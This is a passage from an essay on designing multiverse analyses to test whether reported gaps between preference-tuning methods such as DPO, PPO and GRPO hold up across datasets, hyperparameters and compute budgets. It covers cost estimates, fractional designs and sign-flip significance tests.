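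Failed runs are harder to handle. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2023), in *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses*, point out that some problems with a specification appear only when it runs. They built a dashboard that lets analysts spot these problems early, stop, and revise the list. Removing failed runs can bias a comparison of methods, because a method that collapses at one setting in three would look as reliable as one that never collapses. The main curve should therefore include failed runs, except those caused by hardware faults or bugs, and a second curve can leave out all failed runs.

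Registering these rules in advance makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* recommends preregistering the whole multiverse, which commits the team to its hypotheses but leaves room to explore.

### Crossed and nested choices

Two choices are crossed if every option of one appears with every option of the other. The dataset, the starting model and the judge apply in the same way to every method, so the team can cross them with the method. A choice is nested if its options exist only within one method, as with the number of samples in rejection sampling.

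β looks like a shared choice, but it should be nested, because the same number means different things in DPO and SimPO. The learning rate is a borderline case. It has the same unit everywhere, but the methods work best at different rates, so here each method has its own low, middle and high rate. Where two methods' ranges overlap, the team can also report the gap at equal rates.

| Choice | Options | Crossed or nested |
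|---|---|---|
| Preference dataset | Six, each cut to 60,000 pairs | Crossed |
| Starting model | 4 and 8 billion parameters | Crossed |
| Judge | Two | Crossed, no extra training |
| Score | Raw or length-controlled win rate | Crossed, no extra training |
| Learning rate | Three per recipe, spanning a factor of ten | Nested |
| β in both kinds of DPO | 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | Nested |
| KL weight in GRPO | 0, 0.001, 0.01 | Nested |
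| Answers per prompt in rejection sampling | 4, 8, 16 | Nested |

The crossed choices give 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 shared specifications. Each method also has nine settings of its own, so any two methods can be paired in 81 ways within each specification, or 3,888 ways in all. Plotting every pair would mix good settings of one method with poor settings of the other, so it is clearer to summarise each method's nine settings within each specification and then take the difference. This leaves 48 gaps per pair of methods.

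### Tuning budgets and the expected best score

The summary depends on how much tuning a team can afford. Dodge and colleagues proposed a suitable measure in *Show Your Work* (2019): the expected best score after $k$ random trials. Let $v_{(1)}\le\dots\le v_{(N)}$ be the scores of a method's $N$ settings in ascending order. If each trial picks a setting at random, with repeats allowed, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of }k]=\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^k-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^k\right]$$

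The bracket is the probability that the $i$-th lowest score is the best of the $k$ trials. With $k=1$ the formula gives the average score, which a team can expect if it picks one defensible setting and never tunes. As $k$ grows, the result approaches the best score in the grid.

Suppose method A has three settings that score 50, 54 and 58, and method B has three that score 48, 52 and 56 (invented numbers). With equal numbers of trials, A is always 2 points ahead. But suppose one run of A takes as much compute as eight runs of B, roughly the ratio between reinforcement learning and DPO in the two studies above.

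| Compute, in runs of A | Trials of A | A's expected best | Trials of B | B's expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 54.0 | 8 | 55.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 55.8 | 16 | 56.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 56.7 | 24 | 56.0 |

With equal compute, B is ahead until the budget covers three runs of A. Equal trials show which method is better after similar tuning effort, and equal compute shows which one a team with a fixed budget should choose. Both comparisons are fair, and the analysis should report both.

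Ivison and colleagues give an example of how much compute can matter. To speed up PPO, they sampled answers for more prompts at once and sometimes drew several answers per prompt. On UltraFeedback, PPO averaged 61.7 after 60 hours of training, 61.4 in a 32-hour version and 61.1 in a 12-hour version. DPO averaged 61.0 after nine hours. PPO's lead shrinks from 0.7 points to 0.1 as its training time approaches DPO's, even without counting the time for its reward model. The hours are only roughly comparable because the team used two sizes of computing cluster, and differences this small could be noise.

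A method with more trials is also more likely to get a high score by chance. If eight settings are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the eight will score about 1.4 points above the average. Matching compute would give DPO this advantage over a method with a single trial. Scoring the chosen model on new prompts removes the luck that came from the test, but the luck that came from training remains unless the model is also retrained with a new seed.

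### What the full grid would cost

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* reports GPU-hours that allow a rough estimate of the compute needed. Nine DPO runs on UltraFeedback took 72 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours at 4 billion parameters and 169 at 8 billion, or about 8 and 19 per run. On the much larger Dolci dataset, the same models took about 99 and 105 GPU-hours per run, so cutting each dataset to 60,000 pairs saves most of the compute.

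Recipes that sample fresh answers take more compute. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li's SGRPO run took 2.8 GPU-hours and DPO took 0.33, a ratio of 8.5. The training times that Ivison and colleagues report for PPO and DPO have a ratio of 8. A factor of 8 is therefore a reasonable first guess for all three sampling recipes, though it could be far off, since the ratio in Li's runs at 0.5 billion parameters was almost 90.

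Each recipe needs 6 × 2 × 9 = 108 runs per seed, 54 at each size. These take about 1,450 GPU-hours for offline DPO and about 11,600 for each of the other three recipes, or roughly 36,000 in total. With two seeds, the design needs 864 runs and about 72,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $217,000 at the $3 per GPU-hour that Li assumes. Reward models would add a few hundred GPU-hours. This is a lot of compute for a university group, but less than Ahrabian and colleagues used to compare three direct methods.

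### Running fewer or shorter experiments

A fractional design runs a balanced part of the grid. Number the learning rates 1 to 3 and the strength settings (β, KL weight or number of samples) 1 to 3. Instead of all nine combinations, each dataset gets three:

| Datasets | Combinations (learning rate, strength) |
|---|---|
| First and fourth | (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) |
| Second and fifth | (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 1) |
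| Third and sixth | (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 2) |

Every learning rate and every strength appears once on each dataset, and all nine combinations appear across the datasets. This cuts the study to 288 runs and about 24,000 GPU-hours, or $72,000. Evaluation would add about 3,200 hours at the rate in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, a rate that covers two judges and many intermediate checkpoints.

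Running only a fraction of the combinations gives less detail about the settings. On the first dataset, the highest learning rate always occurs with the highest β, so the team can't tell their effects apart. Comparing datasets separates the effects only if they are similar on each dataset. For DPO they may not be, since its best settings on Dolci did badly on UltraFeedback at the larger model sizes. The fractional design is therefore good for estimating the average gap between methods, but it can't reliably show how β and the learning rate interact.

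An alternative is to run a random sample of the specifications. Liu and colleagues tested how much of a multiverse an analyst must run to find out which choices matter most. Their round-robin method cycles through every option of every choice, each time drawing a random specification that uses that option and hasn't run yet, so it covers rare options early. On a real multiverse of 2,977 specifications, this method gave the correct ranking of the important choices after running 9.7% of the specifications on average, compared with 16.2% for plain random sampling. Across all their tests, running about 20% of the specifications was enough on average.

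These percentages may not carry over to a grid of training runs, because the grid is much smaller. Sampling 9.7% of 2,977 specifications gives about 290 analyses, whereas sampling 20% of the 108 settings for one recipe gives only about 22 runs. Round-robin sampling also did no better than plain random sampling in their synthetic test with an interaction between two choices, and interactions are the main interest here.

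Round-robin sampling also distorts averages, because rare options appear too often. Liu and colleagues correct this by weighting each result by its probability under plain random sampling divided by its probability under round-robin sampling. An option that makes up 10% of the multiverse but 30% of the sample gets a weight of about a third. In their tests, the corrected averages were about as accurate as those from plain random sampling. To compare methods, the team should draw shared specifications this way and run every recipe on each one, so that both scores are available for every gap between two recipes.

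Their dashboard shows the average effect with a confidence interval while the analyses run, and they suggest that users might move on once the interval is narrow and excludes zero. That works for exploration, but in a test of whether one method is better, stopping as soon as the interval excludes zero raises the risk of a false positive, because each check is another chance for the interval to exclude zero by luck. A rule based only on the interval's width largely avoids this.

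A team could also reduce compute by training all nine settings for 30% of a full run and finishing only the best three. This takes 9 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.7 = 4.8 full runs instead of 9, which reduces the full grid from 72,000 to about 39,000 GPU-hours. For DPO on UltraFeedback, chat rankings about 30% of the way through training had correlations of 0.65 to 0.85 with the final ones. This evidence covers only comparisons between settings of DPO. Comparing different methods at an early checkpoint would be misleading, since RAFT++ led GRPO early in training and then fell behind in Xiong and colleagues' study. This approach suits a study of peak performance, because it leaves the average over all settings unknown.

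Scoring several saved checkpoints from each run can also show how the length of training affects the gap, and it requires no extra training. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO for three epochs, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising, GSM8K accuracy peaked after one epoch, and scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, peaked after half an epoch. A checkpoint halfway through a long run isn't quite the same as the end of a short one, though, because the learning rate usually falls during a run.

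Each additional run can either test a new setting or repeat an earlier one with a second seed. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* trained one model per setting and assumed that noise was the same in every setting. It suggests modelling the noise separately, so that extra seeds go to the settings where results vary most.

### When a gap survives

Describing how a reported gap changes when the other choices vary takes more than one number. Let $g_s$ be the gap under shared specification $s$, and $g_0$ the gap a paper reported. The median of the $g_s$ is the typical gap, and its ratio to $g_0$ shows how much of the reported gap remains. The share of specifications where $g_s$ has the same sign as $g_0$ shows how often the method that led in the paper still leads.

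The fourth measure separates a consistent lead from one that depends on the other choices. Rewolinski and colleagues divide a decision's total effect into a main effect and interactions. When the decision is a choice between two methods, their formulas reduce to a simple expression. Two scores that differ by $g$ have a variance of $g^2/4$, so the total effect is the mean of $g_s^2/4$, and the main effect is $\bar g^2/4$, where $\bar g$ is the average gap. The main effect's share of the total is therefore

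$$\frac{\bar g^2}{\bar g^2+\operatorname{Var}(g_s)}$$

It is 1 if the gap is the same everywhere and 0 if the gaps cancel out. The table shows all four measures for the curves from published numbers.

| Measure | Li, SGRPO − DPO | Ivison and colleagues, PPO − DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reported gap | 8.9 | 0.7 |
| Median gap | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Median as a share of the reported gap | 2% | about 90% |
| Same sign as the reported gap | 3 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
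| Main effect as a share of the method's total effect | 18% | 69% |

How much of the gap remains depends on the choice of $g_0$. The abstract of the PPO study reports a lead of "up to" 1.2 points in general domains, and if $g_0$ is set to that figure, only half the gap remains. A team should therefore state, before it starts, which reported gap it is testing.

Noise lowers the main effect's share, because random variation between runs looks like an interaction. PPO's leads on the five datasets have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The two different averages reported for PPO on UltraFeedback suggest that noise alone could produce a spread of about that size. The 31% left for interactions could therefore be entirely noise, which could be checked only by repeating the runs with different seeds.

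In the same calculation, the dataset accounts for 96% of the variance across the ten PPO and DPO averages, the method's main effect for less than 3%, and their interaction for about 1%. One method can therefore lead consistently even when the choice of dataset affects the results far more.

One possible rule is that a gap counts as robust if the median gap is at least half the reported one, at least three quarters of the specifications agree in sign, and a joint test gives p < 0.05. These thresholds are arbitrary, so the team must set them in advance. It should apply them separately to each quality, such as coding or safety. Li's gap fails this rule because its median is too small. The gap found by Ivison and colleagues passes on size and sign, but a sign-flip test on five datasets can't reach p < 0.05.

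### A sign-flip test with independent blocks

The joint test has to account for the overlap between specifications. Results from two judges scoring the same answers aren't independent, and neither are results from two model sizes trained on the same preferences. In this design, the dataset is the natural independent block. Each of the six blocks contains eight gaps, from two model sizes, two judges and two kinds of score.

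The test then works as in the earlier invented example with five datasets. The statistic is the median of all 48 gaps, and the test flips the signs of the eight gaps in a block together.

With $B$ blocks, the p-value can't be lower than $2/2^B$.

| Independent datasets | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 0.004 |

The test needs at least six blocks to reach p < 0.05, and even with six, a small lead for the other method on one dataset is enough to miss that threshold. Suppose one method's average leads on six datasets are 2.1, 1.4, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2 points (invented numbers), and the test uses their mean. Four of the 2⁶ = 64 patterns of swaps give a mean at least as far from zero, so p = 0.0625.

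Six datasets are also too few to test every pair of recipes. Four recipes form six pairs, so a Bonferroni correction would require p < 0.05/6 = 0.0083 for each. The team would have to name one main comparison in advance and treat the other five as exploratory.

Using nine datasets would solve both problems. In the fractional design, running nine datasets with one seed and repeating three of them with a second seed takes the same number of training runs as running six datasets with two seeds. Nine datasets also fit the rotation of settings, with three datasets for each set of combinations. If the smallest of the nine leads were reversed, as in the example, the p-value could still be as low as 4/512 = 0.0078, just under the corrected threshold. The three repeated datasets would give a rough estimate of seed noise.

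Finding nine independent datasets may be difficult. Ivison and colleagues list 14 preference datasets, but these include two releases of Chatbot Arena and two ways of scoring UltraFeedback. Only five distinct datasets have at least 60,000 pairs, so a team would need newer data, such as Dolci, or smaller samples. Splitting one large dataset into nine parts would provide the required number, but the result would apply only to that dataset.

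The test also assumes that the method labels are interchangeable if the methods are equally good. This holds when both methods have the same number of trials. When they have equal compute instead, the method that uses less compute per trial gets more trials, so its expected best score is higher even if both methods' scores follow the same distribution. The test can still be used to compare which method gives better results at equal compute, provided the gaps would be spread symmetrically around zero if neither did.
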